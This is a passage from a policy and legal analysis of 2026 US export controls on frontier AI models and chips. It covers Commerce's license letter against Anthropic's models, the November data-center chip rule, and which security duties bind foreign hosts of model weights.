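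The courts never decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company dropped the case after Commerce lifted the requirement, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion.

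### How Commerce lifted the requirement

Commerce ended the restriction in two steps.

| Date of letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | License needed for every foreign person | License needed for every foreign person |
| June 26 | No license needed for listed organizations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own; still needed for other foreign persons | No change |
| June 30 | No license needed | No license needed |

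The June 26 list covered more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as reserving the right to change the list "at any time".

Commerce released Mythos 5 first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. Officials could vet the 100 organizations receiving it, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5. They were concerned partly about who had Mythos 5. Semafor had earlier reported that the government thought some of Anthropic's partners were too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

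Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on July 1. Some earlier Mythos 5 partners did not regain access as soon as the license requirement ended, because Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access for other American and foreign organizations. Commerce therefore kept some influence over who received the model, even without a license requirement.

### What Anthropic promised

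In his June 30 letter, Lutnick listed three commitments. Anthropic would look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols and standards for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The company gave more detail in its own announcement. It had already trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, at the cost of refusing more harmless programming requests. It also promised to:

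- give government evaluators early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with staff to help them;
- tell the government promptly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- set up teams and provide computing power for joint research;
- work toward a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

These published commitments concern what users can get a model to do and what the government learns before a release. None specifically concerns protecting weights from theft or securing foreign data centers. An industry security standard could eventually cover weights, but Anthropic did not say that it would. Spencer Fane says the specific terms of the commitments remain undisclosed, so they could include more than the summaries show.

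Commerce also put any commitments it obtained in a weak legal form. Breaching a license condition would violate the EAR, but Commerce withdrew the license requirement instead of granting a license, so these promises are not license conditions. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", so the published penalty for breaking a promise is another letter reimposing the requirement.

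After June 30, Anthropic could again send the weights of either model to most foreign hosts without any license that BIS would insist on.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI also held back a model that month. On June 26 it announced that it was delaying the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, according to Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). OpenAI released the model first to a small group of partners and gave the government their details. Semafor described these partners as "government-approved", a somewhat stronger claim than OpenAI's statement that it had shared their participation with officials.

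OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step" and expected to make the model more widely available within weeks. Axios reported that OpenAI also said the government's reviews were not sustainable.

The restriction on GPT-5.6 appears to have been based on a request rather than a license requirement. On June 2, President Trump had signed an executive order that let developers voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create mandatory licensing. But OpenAI made its decision two weeks after Commerce had forced a competitor's models offline, and HSF Kramer questioned how voluntary the reviews could be in those circumstances. In July, when a congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit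 the dissemination of the models".

### Speed against predictability

The main argument for the letter is speed. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argues that if officials believe a jailbreak has given foreign users access to dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and judge the technical merits later. Commerce acted three days after the models' release. Writing a general rule would have taken months, and BIS had been promising a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule for more than a year. Although a developer can cut off a closed model at any time, doing so cannot undo an attack already carried out with the model's help.

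Commerce could have limited the letter to users in China, Russia and the other countries that section 744.22 covers, but that narrower order might also have failed, because a hacker in Beijing can connect through a computer in Virginia.

The outcome only partly supports this argument. Anthropic improved its filter within weeks, and a Commerce spokesman presented the quick resolution as a success. Whether the company would have done so without an order depends on whose account of the earlier talks is correct. The letter also cut off access for foreign engineers at Anthropic who might have helped improve the filter, until Commerce exempted them for Mythos 5 two weeks later.

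Critics objected to the lack of rules as much as to the shutdown itself. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that such volatility is bad for security and confuses markets. Commerce published no test for when a jailbreak justifies a license requirement, so other developers could not tell whether their models would need one. Spencer Fane found no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal in the June 30 letter. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, called for intermediate options. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to set out a transparent process for doing so in law.

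Commerce's use of this power without published criteria also invites suspicion about its motives. In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* describes the June letter as selective treatment of a disfavored firm. No public evidence proves that the earlier dispute caused the letter, and Amazon's report provides an independent explanation. Still, Commerce could have answered the suspicion more easily if it had published a standard and applied it to every developer.

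Foreign governments and companies had the least say. Axios reported that the shutdown had weakened allies' cyber defenses. The exemptions of June 26 went only to American organizations. Semafor reported that European officials and other allies expressed frustration at their new dependence on decisions in Washington. The shutdown was at odds with the exports program, under which American officials were asking other governments to build public services on American AI. A ministry that had bought a package built around Fable 5 would have lost its model overnight because of a letter it had no right to see.

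More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives, some from Adobe and Nvidia, asked Commerce in a letter to lift the controls. They wrote that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that Chinese models were only months behind, according to *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions* (Ortutay, 2026). On that view, the order took a tool from defenders without taking any from attackers.

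*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an essay in Foreign Policy In Focus, makes a similar point about OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale throughout. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated 32-step attack against a company network in one of ten attempts. An earlier version of Mythos had succeeded more often.

This objection is strong against the reason for the letter, since weaker models could reproduce what Amazon found. It is less convincing for Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The essay also compares the order to the failed American attempts to control encryption in the 1990s, when the mathematics was already public. But Fable 5's weights were not public, and Commerce easily made the model unavailable around the world because one company controlled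 access to it. Commerce could not remove similar abilities from the market without sending letters to other American developers, and it has no such power over Chinese developers.

### Use of the power since June

No second letter requiring a license for a named AI model appears to have become public by early December 2026. But BIS sends these letters privately, and the June letter became public because Anthropic had to explain to its customers why two products had disappeared. A letter about an unreleased model would not disrupt any customers, so it could stay secret for much longer.

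Officials still treat the power as available. Stan (2026) reports in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* that Michael, a senior Pentagon official, told The Information in October that export controls could rein in AI developers. When BIS repealed the AI Diffusion Rule the following month, it deleted the list entry for model weights but kept its authority to send "is informed" letters.

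## The November 2026 controls on chips for foreign data centers

In the document that repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS created two license requirements for advanced chips. The first applies when a supplier knows that its chips are going to a data center that rents a large amount of computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The second applies to chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Neither requirement covers AI models, but models need chips to run on, so both affect which companies abroad can host American AI.

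### Renting what a company cannot buy

A company headquartered in Beijing already needed a license to receive advanced American chips anywhere in the world, but it could rent the same chips from a data center in Malaysia. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing capacity is not an export. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), US controls therefore did not stop a data center from serving customers who could not have received the chips themselves.

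BIS closed much of this gap with a new section of the EAR, § 744.24. An exporter now needs a license if it has "knowledge" that advanced chips will be used in a data center that supplies more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies from Macau or Country Group D:5. A company counts as coming from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. BIS called the new control "a logical extension of existing controls".

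The rule applies to data centers based on where their customers come from, not where the data centers are located. For example, it covers a data center in Frankfurt with a large Chinese customer. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, instead describes a restriction on sales to data centers in arms-embargoed nations.

The control applies to advanced chips, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology, according to Morrison Foerster. It does not apply to high-bandwidth memory sold separately. BIS also ruled out the usual *de minimis* exemption, which can free a foreign-made product from US controls if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value. A covered American chip therefore remains controlled after a Taiwanese manufacturer builds it into a server.

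BIS will review license applications for these rentals case by case instead of banning them. Its policy on selling the best chips to the same customers is stricter. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains that BIS still presumes denial for most advanced chips going to Chinese companies. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are too powerful for the exception BIS made in January 2026. In principle, a Beijing company therefore has a better chance of renting Blackwell chips in Malaysia than of buying them, although BIS can still refuse the license.

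### What a supplier has to know

Under the EAR, a company has "knowledge" of something if it is certain of it or aware of a high probability that it is true or will happen. BIS can infer that awareness from a company's deliberate disregard or avoidance of the facts. Suppose a distributor sells 1,000 chips to a Malaysian operator whose website names a Chinese AI developer as its main customer. The distributor can't escape the license requirement by not asking who will use the chips.

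The rule also covers indirect access. If the Malaysian operator leases its servers to a cloud company in Singapore, which rents them to a developer in Shanghai, the operator is still supplying computing power to a Chinese company. BIS expects data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence on their customers", including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or a D:5 country. A small Chinese investor would not by itself make a Singaporean startup count as Chinese, but the data center has to check the startup's ownership to find that out.

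BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each customer, saying that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption matters for a company like ByteDance, a Beijing firm that recommends videos to a huge audience and also develops language models. The same chips can do both jobs, and a data center operator can usually see how heavily a customer is using its chips more easily than what the customer is using them for. So the operator may have to rely on the customer's word or on terms in the contract.

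### How many chips reach the threshold

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works with. If the chip can work at several levels of precision, its TPP is the highest result. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit values, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which also works out to about 15,800 per chip. At that rate, 12,000,000 TPP is about 760 H100s.

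Newer chips reach the threshold in smaller numbers. The figures below follow from Nvidia's published speeds.

| Nvidia chip | TPP of one chip | Chips that reach 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | About 15,800 | About 760 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | About 36,000 | About 333 |
| GB300 (later Blackwell) | About 60,000 | About 200 |

Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72, so three full racks exceed the threshold.

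That is little computing power by the standards of frontier AI. Running at 40 percent of their top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the amount of training above which the 2025 rule controlled a model's weights. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same TPP. That cluster would have been almost three times the 760-H100 threshold. A few hundred chips are still enough to fine-tune a large model or run one for many users. BIS said it wanted to prevent both training and running advanced models that could support military or intelligence work.

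TPP measures speed, so the length of a rental doesn't affect the total. A customer that rents 800 H100s for a week is over the threshold, while one that rents 700 for three years is under it.

A customer could also try to stay below the threshold by renting 700 H100s at each of several sites. BIS therefore adds together "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two buildings in Johor that pass work back and forth would count as one data center. Unconnected sites run by five unrelated operators probably would not, even if the same Chinese company rented 700 H100s at each. The company would have difficulty training one model across the five sites, but it could easily run copies of a finished model at each.

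It is less clear how to count several customers at one site. Morrison Foerster refers to computing power supplied to "companies" from the restricted countries, while Wiley refers to "an entity". If ten unrelated Chinese customers each rent 100 H100s, the data center is over the threshold on the first reading and far below it on the second. A cautious operator would add them together. Morrison Foerster advised companies to comment to BIS on the threshold and the method of aggregation.

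### Chips and services already abroad

The control still applies after a chip arrives. The EAR define an in-country transfer to include a change in an item's use or user within the same foreign country, so an operator that bought chips to serve Malaysian banks needs a license before it rents more than the threshold amount to a Chinese company. The requirement applies to whichever company has the chips at that point, even if it had no part in the original export.

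BIS gave data centers already supplying this much computing power until February 17, 2027, 90 days from the rule's effective date, to obtain a license if they want to continue. BIS says an operator that continues without one will "face future export restrictions", which could mean losing access to the next generation of chips. A separate 30-day allowance covers some shipments already on their way.

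The rule's treatment of existing services is probably its weakest part legally. Operators could rely on BIS's published opinions when they signed these contracts, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legal status of past deployments "significant but contestable". If an operator keeps serving the same customer with the same chips, it is hard to say what it has exported or transferred since the rule took effect. This may be why BIS threatened restrictions on future shipments.

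Many people doubt that BIS has the power to regulate remote access itself. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, would let BIS control a foreign person's use of restricted items through the internet or a cloud service. BIS wrote § 744.24 without that power, so it attached the license requirement to the chips and what their holders do with them. As a result, the section appears not to cover chips that never leave the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent an H100 in Virginia unless some other restriction applied.

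Wiley concludes that BIS has materially narrowed its old position on cloud computing without entirely reversing it.

### The five countries and the American exemption

Under the second requirement, anyone who ships advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a license, regardless of who the data center's customers are. BIS said these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

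BIS exempted shipments to companies that are headquartered in the United States or have an ultimate parent headquartered there. The exemption depends on reports, which are due every month according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Morrison Foerster says the party that exports or transfers the chips must file the reports.

Suppose an American cloud company and a Malaysian rival each order 2,000 GB300s for neighboring sites in Johor. The American company's supplier can ship at once and report the shipment. The Malaysian company's supplier has to apply for a license, wait while several departments review the application, and accept any conditions BIS attaches. A customer who needs computing power soon will probably choose the American company. A Malaysian startup that can't get a license for its own chips can rent the American company's chips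 without one.

Under the new rule, a German or Japanese cloud company in Johor is in the same position as a Malaysian one. The 2025 rule would have given German and Japanese companies much the same path as American ones. A Malaysian data center company could avoid the new requirement by selling itself to an American parent, so it has a reason to consider the kind of sale that G42 has explored in the UAE.

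The new rule is looser for American companies than the one it replaced. Published accounts of the exemption mention no limit like the 2025 rule's 7% ceiling for a single country. But an American company that rents more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese customers from Johor is subject to § 744.24 like anyone else.

The five-country requirement could also complicate the sovereign cloud that an American consortium is to build for the Malaysian government. The exemption may cover the chips if an American company owns and runs them, but the supplier will need a license if the Malaysian government owns them, which would better fit the idea of a sovereign cloud.

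### No security standard for the host

BIS expects data centers to investigate their customers, but it announced no new standard for protecting the building, its computers or the models inside. Neither BIS's summary and explanation of the rule nor Morrison Foerster's account of § 744.24 mentions one. The only software and technology the section covers are those associated with the chips, and BIS deleted the entry for model weights in the same document.

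Customer checks can keep a Chinese developer from training its own model on American chips, but they do little to stop an employee of a Malaysian data center from copying an American developer's model weights onto a drive.

BIS has attached conditions to other chip sales. Its January 2026 policy on sales to China requires the buyer to screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access (Federal Register, 2026). Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) finds that the administration has imposed many of the 2025 rule's enhanced controls and customer checks through bilateral deals and individual cases. BIS could likewise use licenses under the new rule to require a Malaysian operator to meet a security standard before it receives chips.

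In the five countries, however, American cloud companies are exempt from the license requirement, and they are the most likely hosts for American closed models. A local operator may face security conditions in its license to run an open-weight model that anyone can download, while an American company holds far more valuable weights without a license. The American company has good commercial reasons to protect those weights, and its security may well be better, but the new rule does not require it to protect them.

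### Megaspeed and the evidence of diversion

The best-known suspected case of diversion in the region involves Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed, an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company, had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips, and that the Commerce Department was investigating whether the company had helped Chinese companies get around export controls. Nvidia said at the time that it had found no reason to believe anyone had diverted the chips.

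The case became much more prominent in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. Stan reported that US officials still suspected Megaspeed of passing on Nvidia chips. The Information reported that the relationship had enabled more than $7 billion in sales of Nvidia chips to China.

The claims about Megaspeed remain suspicions and press reports, and they could describe two kinds of conduct. If someone moved the chips into China without a license, that was already illegal, and the new requirement for Singapore gives BIS a chance to stop similar purchases in advance. If Megaspeed kept the chips in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese companies, US export controls generally allowed it, but § 744.24 now requires a license above the threshold.

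Other evidence suggests that chips have moved through the region under false pretenses. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone on to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. This supports the choice of Singapore and Malaysia but has no bearing on the choice of Brazil.

A Chinese company can also try to have its own chips made abroad. Earlier rules require a chip factory to presume that certain advanced chips are meant for data centers, and therefore need a license, unless it can show otherwise. BIS reduced the ways to overcome that presumption when the chip's designer, or the designer's parent company, is in a place where AI chips can't be sent without a license. This makes it harder for a Chinese designer to order advanced chips through a company in Singapore.

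### Objections to the rule

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) identifies disputes over the choice of countries, the cost of compliance and the government's capacity to enforce the rule.

According to BIS's summary, it chose the five countries because of the risk of diversion, but the summary includes no figures and no test that a country could meet to get off the list. Singapore was reviewing the rule the day after BIS released it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Smugglers can switch to a sixth country. BIS answers that the Secretary of Commerce can add countries, but each addition will come after chips have started to move through the new route.

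The costs fall unevenly. A large American cloud company already has staff who check customers and file reports, while a small data center in Thailand may have to hire lawyers to trace the owners of a customer's parent company. Banks and hospitals in the five countries may pay more or wait longer for computing power even though they have nothing to do with China. BIS limited the burden by setting a threshold, exempting recommender systems and giving existing services 90 days. These measures help data centers that serve Chinese companies, but in the five countries a local operator with no Chinese customers still needs a license for its first chip.

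Enforcement will be difficult because a Chinese developer can rent chips through a shell company, and an operator that profits from the contract has little reason to investigate its customer. BIS could put companies and individuals on the Entity List, its list of foreign parties that need a license for American goods. It also relies on the threat of penalties for whole countries. It said it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions, further license requirements or a lower export status. This threat gives governments a reason to police their own data centers, but the United States also wants them to buy American AI, so it may hesitate to punish them.

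BIS credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule, an unusual arrangement that adds to the doubts about enforcement. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS still has to issue the licenses, answer companies' questions and investigate violations under a text that other agencies drafted.

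China objected for different reasons. Its Commerce Ministry warned on November 17 that it would take countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The rule took effect two days later. The comment period closes in January, about a month before existing services need licenses, and BIS can still change the rule after it closes.

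## Which security duties still bind a host of American model weights abroad

Since the repeal of November 2026, no published US regulation appears to require any particular foreign data center to protect an American model's weights from theft. California and the European Union have laws that bear on the security of weights, but those laws bind the model's developer. They affect a separate host only if the developer puts matching terms in its contract. BIS may have imposed duties on some hosts through chip licenses, which it does not publish.

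| Source of a duty | Legally binding? | Names model weights? | Whom it binds | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAR | Yes | Not since November 2026 | Exporters and hosts | BIS | Fines, prison, loss of American exports |
| Data Center VEU | Yes, once BIS approves a host | Probably not | No known holder | BIS | Loss of approval, EAR penalties |
| Chip license conditions | Yes | Unknown | Parties to the license | BIS | Loss of the license, EAR penalties |
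| Hosting contract | Yes, between the parties | Depends on the contract | The host | The developer | Damages, loss of the contract |
| Developer's safety framework | Not by itself | Usually | The developer | Mainly the developer | Damage to its reputation |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Large developers | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Article 55, EU AI Act | Yes | Only in the Act's preamble | Developers of the most capable models sold in the EU | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

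### The export regulations

BIS ended the license requirement for model weights when it deleted ECCN 4E091, but it kept its jurisdiction over them. The EAR still apply to a closed model's weights because they are unpublished American technology. Most of these weights now appear to fall into EAR99, the category for items that no specific entry describes. EAR99 items need a license mainly for embargoed countries such as Iran and for the users and uses that Part 744 restricts.

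A foreign host still has a duty not to pass the weights to a prohibited recipient. If a Malaysian data center knowingly gave a copy to a Chinese company on the Entity List without a license, it would violate the EAR. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The civil penalty can reach about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also cut the data center off from American exports.

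None of this requires the host to protect the weights from theft, because a data center whose model is stolen has not exported it. The remaining controls are much narrower than the 2025 entry was. Sending the weights to an ordinary commercial company in Shanghai would probably no longer need a license unless the sender knew of a prohibited use, although the developer's contract with the host would almost certainly forbid the transfer.

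The EAR do contain an incentive to encrypt. Under section 734.18, sending or storing technology abroad does not count as an export if the technology stays end-to-end encrypted to a specified standard and nobody deliberately stores it in Russia or a Country Group D:5 country. A company benefits from this only if the export would otherwise need a license, and weights going to most hosts no longer need one. A host also has to decrypt the weights to run the model.

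### The Data Center VEU program

BIS created Data Center VEU status in October 2024 with *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), three months before the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS adapted the status from a 2007 program that let approved companies in China and India receive controlled goods without individual licenses. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2024) expected BIS to grant the new status to companies whose security and export controls it considered very robust.

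The original terms are in § 748.15 of the EAR, *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*. An exporter or data center operator applies by asking BIS for an advisory opinion and listing the items the operator wants. The End-User Review Committee, a group of officials, then considers the operator's compliance record, its links with other companies, its ability "to guard against both the misuse and diversion of computing resources", and whether someone should inspect the site first. If the committee approves, BIS adds the operator to a public list.

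BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* requires the applicant to describe the physical and digital security of each site, its rules on employee access, and its plans for cybersecurity, logging, staff vetting and incident reporting. The applicant must normally also list its current and potential customers and explain how it will keep Chinese equipment out of the data center. BIS set no minimum level of protection in the 2024 text and did not mention model weights.

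An applicant's description of its security still has more legal force under § 748.15 than in the exports program, where Commerce also asked for one. The description counts as a continuing statement of fact, and the operator must promptly report any material change. If an operator told BIS that guards patrolled the site at night and later dismissed them, it would have to report the change, and BIS could suspend or revoke the approval. The operator must also report twice a year on its chips, how it is using them and what each customer does with them. US officials can inspect its records on site.

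It is less clear how much of the program is still in force. Supplement No. 10, which the 2025 rule added, was still in the regulations in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Applications (Classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*, and BIS had not changed it by late August. In November BIS listed part 748, which contains all these provisions, among the parts it was amending. Commentators have not described the changes consistently. There are three possibilities:

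- BIS may have restored the terms of October 2024. This fits best with its statement that it was rescinding the regulations that implemented the AI Diffusion Rule. An approved host would have to report changes to its security plan, but no term would name weights.
- BIS may have deleted only the limits on chips. The parts of BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* on where to store weights and how to isolate them would then have no effect, because they apply to models "specified in ECCN 4E091" and that entry no longer exists. Paragraph 14 would be different. It requires the host to give "advanced AI model weights" the highest security rating and does not refer to the deleted entry, so this duty could continue.
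- BIS may have abolished the status, in which case it imposes no duties on anyone.

For now the answer has little practical effect, because no company appears to hold the status. BIS's public list includes companies such as AMD's Chinese subsidiary, but under the older, general program. Nixon Peabody found no approved data centers on the list in October 2024, and BIS does not seem to have announced any since. Few operators had a pressing reason to apply, because BIS never enforced the 2025 rule's worldwide chip license requirement and handled the large Gulf orders through individual licenses.

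The November rule may create some demand for the program. A Malaysian company that buys chips every few months would save time with a single approval, if the program still exists. A Norwegian company would gain nothing, since BIS's 2024 terms cover only destinations where advanced chips need a license. Under those terms, conditions attached to particular items also end once the items no longer need a license.

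### Conditions in chip licenses

If the US government has imposed an unpublished duty to protect weights, that duty is most likely in a chip license. BIS could require a host to protect every model that runs on the licensed chips. It could even copy the 2025 conditions on weights into the license and write out the full definition of a covered model.

Nobody outside the government and the companies involved can tell whether BIS has made protecting model weights a condition of its export licenses. Officials have said the Gulf licenses contain security and reporting requirements, but they didn't mention weights. That is weak evidence either way, since a summary of a few sentences would omit most of a license's terms.

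A host could normally have such a condition only if it is a party to a chip license that is still in force. The Saudi company Humain qualifies, as would a Malaysian company that receives a license from now on. A Norwegian host does not, because its chips need no license. An American company in Malaysia that uses the November exemption has no license either. The Emirati and American companies that BIS approved in July 2026 have probably been released from their earlier conditions, although separate agreements could still bind them.

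A condition of this kind would also depend on the chips. If a host moved the model to servers it had bought without a license, the condition might not apply there unless BIS had written it to cover the model wherever the host kept it.

### Contracts between developers and hosts

Many hosts' security duties probably come mainly from their contracts with the developer. Ordinary hosting contracts can name a security standard, let outside auditors inspect the site, and require the host to report a breach within a set number of hours. A frontier model's developer has good reason to demand more, such as dedicated machines, limits on outgoing data, and encryption keys that only the developer controls. Companies rarely publish these terms.

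Some developers rent machines and run their models themselves. Others give the weights to a cloud company that runs the model for its own customers, which makes the developer more dependent on the contract. According to Amazon's documentation, Amazon copies each model on its Bedrock service into accounts that its own staff operate and the developer cannot enter. The developer then has to rely on Amazon's promises and any audits the developer has negotiated.

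The developer can sue over a breach or switch hosts, but the contract may limit damages. Suppose a developer pays a host $50 million a year under a contract that caps the host's liability at one year's fees. If poor security lets someone steal a model that cost $1 billion to train, the developer can recover at most 5% of that cost, and damages can't undo the theft. Members of the public have even less protection. A hospital attacked by someone using the stolen model would normally have no claim under the contract, and the developer could agree to weaker security without telling anyone.

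American trade secret law gives developers another reason to care how hosts store their weights. It protects weights only if the owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep them secret, so a developer that let its hosts store weights carelessly could weaken its case against a thief. The law punishes theft but does not require the host to prevent it.

### Safety frameworks and California's SB 53

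Most leading developers publish a safety framework, a policy on how they test their models for dangerous abilities and what protections they use. A framework covers the company's models, so its promises can apply wherever the company hosts them.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, covered outside hosts. For models above a certain level of danger, Anthropic promised to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It also had to document how a model would meet this standard in a partner's environment with different safeguards. The promise did not cover the most capable attackers, such as a state program that targeted Anthropic specifically. Anthropic set these duties for itself and could change them, and it has since rewritten the policy.

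California has made such promises enforceable since January 1, 2026. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, almost exactly the threshold in ECCN 4E091. Its strictest duties apply to developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes, among other things, their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer".

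The word "unreleased" is somewhat ambiguous. It most naturally includes a model like Claude or GPT, which the public can use but whose weights the developer has never released. But a developer could argue that a model on general sale has been released. Under that reading, the law would protect only models still in development.

California's law does not specify how good the security has to be. A developer must have a policy, publish it and follow it, but a modest policy can be enough. A developer that promised no host would store weights on shared machines would break the law if it then allowed a Malaysian host to do so, but the same arrangement might be legal if it had made no promise about outside hosts. The developer can also lower its standard if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation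 is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

California may never be told if a model's weights are stolen from a data center abroad, such as one in Johor. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury.

### Article 55 of the EU AI Act

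European law has a stronger penalty but a less precise duty. Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and for "the physical infrastructure of the model". The article does not mention weights, but the Act's preamble lists model theft among the dangers and securing weights among the possible protections.

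An American company that offers a model in the EU has to comply wherever it stores the weights. The article does not limit the duty to servers in Europe, and such a limit would make little sense, because a thief who copies the weights in Abu Dhabi gets the same model that EU customers use.

The EU has partly explained what "adequate" means in a voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply. Under the code, a developer must define which attackers it intends to withstand, keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, and encrypt those weights in storage and in transit. It must also send the European Commission an initial report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, even if no one has been hurt. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all signed the code in 2025. Meta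 refused, so it has to show in some other way that its security is adequate.

The Commission has been able to enforce Article 55 since August 2, 2026. A developer with $20 billion in annual turnover would face a maximum fine of $600 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation of SB 53. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model and restrict its sale in the EU. But it has no power to inspect a data center in Malaysia, so it would rely largely on what the developer told it.

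SB 53 and Article 55 do not bind a company that only stores someone else's model. But the developer may have to answer under them for poor security at the host, so it has a reason to write strict terms into the hosting contract. Both laws apply directly to a developer that hosts its own model, as Google does when it runs Gemini in its own data center.

### One model at three sites

Suppose a California developer has a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. The developer earns more than $500 million a year and sells the model in the EU, so SB 53 and Article 55 bind it wherever it puts the weights. It is considering an American cloud company's cluster in the Emirates, a Malaysian company's data center in Johor, and a Norwegian company's data center in Norway. The table covers only US government requirements.

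| Site | What the 2025 rule would have required | What applies now | What unpublished documents may add |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-owned, in the Emirates | Weights: no license if the site met the security conditions. Chips: licenses or universal validated status for any large number | Weights: no license and no published security standard. Chips: no license if the company and every end user are on BIS's approved list | Security terms under the US–Emirati framework; license conditions if the company is not on the list |
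| Locally owned, in Malaysia | Weights: a license, which BIS would have presumed to refuse. Chips: for any large number, licenses or national validated status | Weights: no license and no published security standard. Chips: a license for new deliveries since November 2026 | Security conditions in the chip license |
| Locally owned, in Norway | Weights: no license if the site met the security conditions. Chips: no license, with a signed certificate | No license for weights or chips, and no published security standard | Probably nothing from the US government |

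In the Emirates, the weights would probably have gone to the same host under either system, but the 2025 rule would have required the host to follow detailed security practices. If a technician copied the weights over the network because nobody had limited outgoing data, the missing limit would itself have breached that rule, even before the theft. Today the developer could sue under its contract, and BIS could remove the host from the approved list, which would be a serious punishment because the host would then need licenses for its next chips. But BIS has published no standard for how the host must protect weights.

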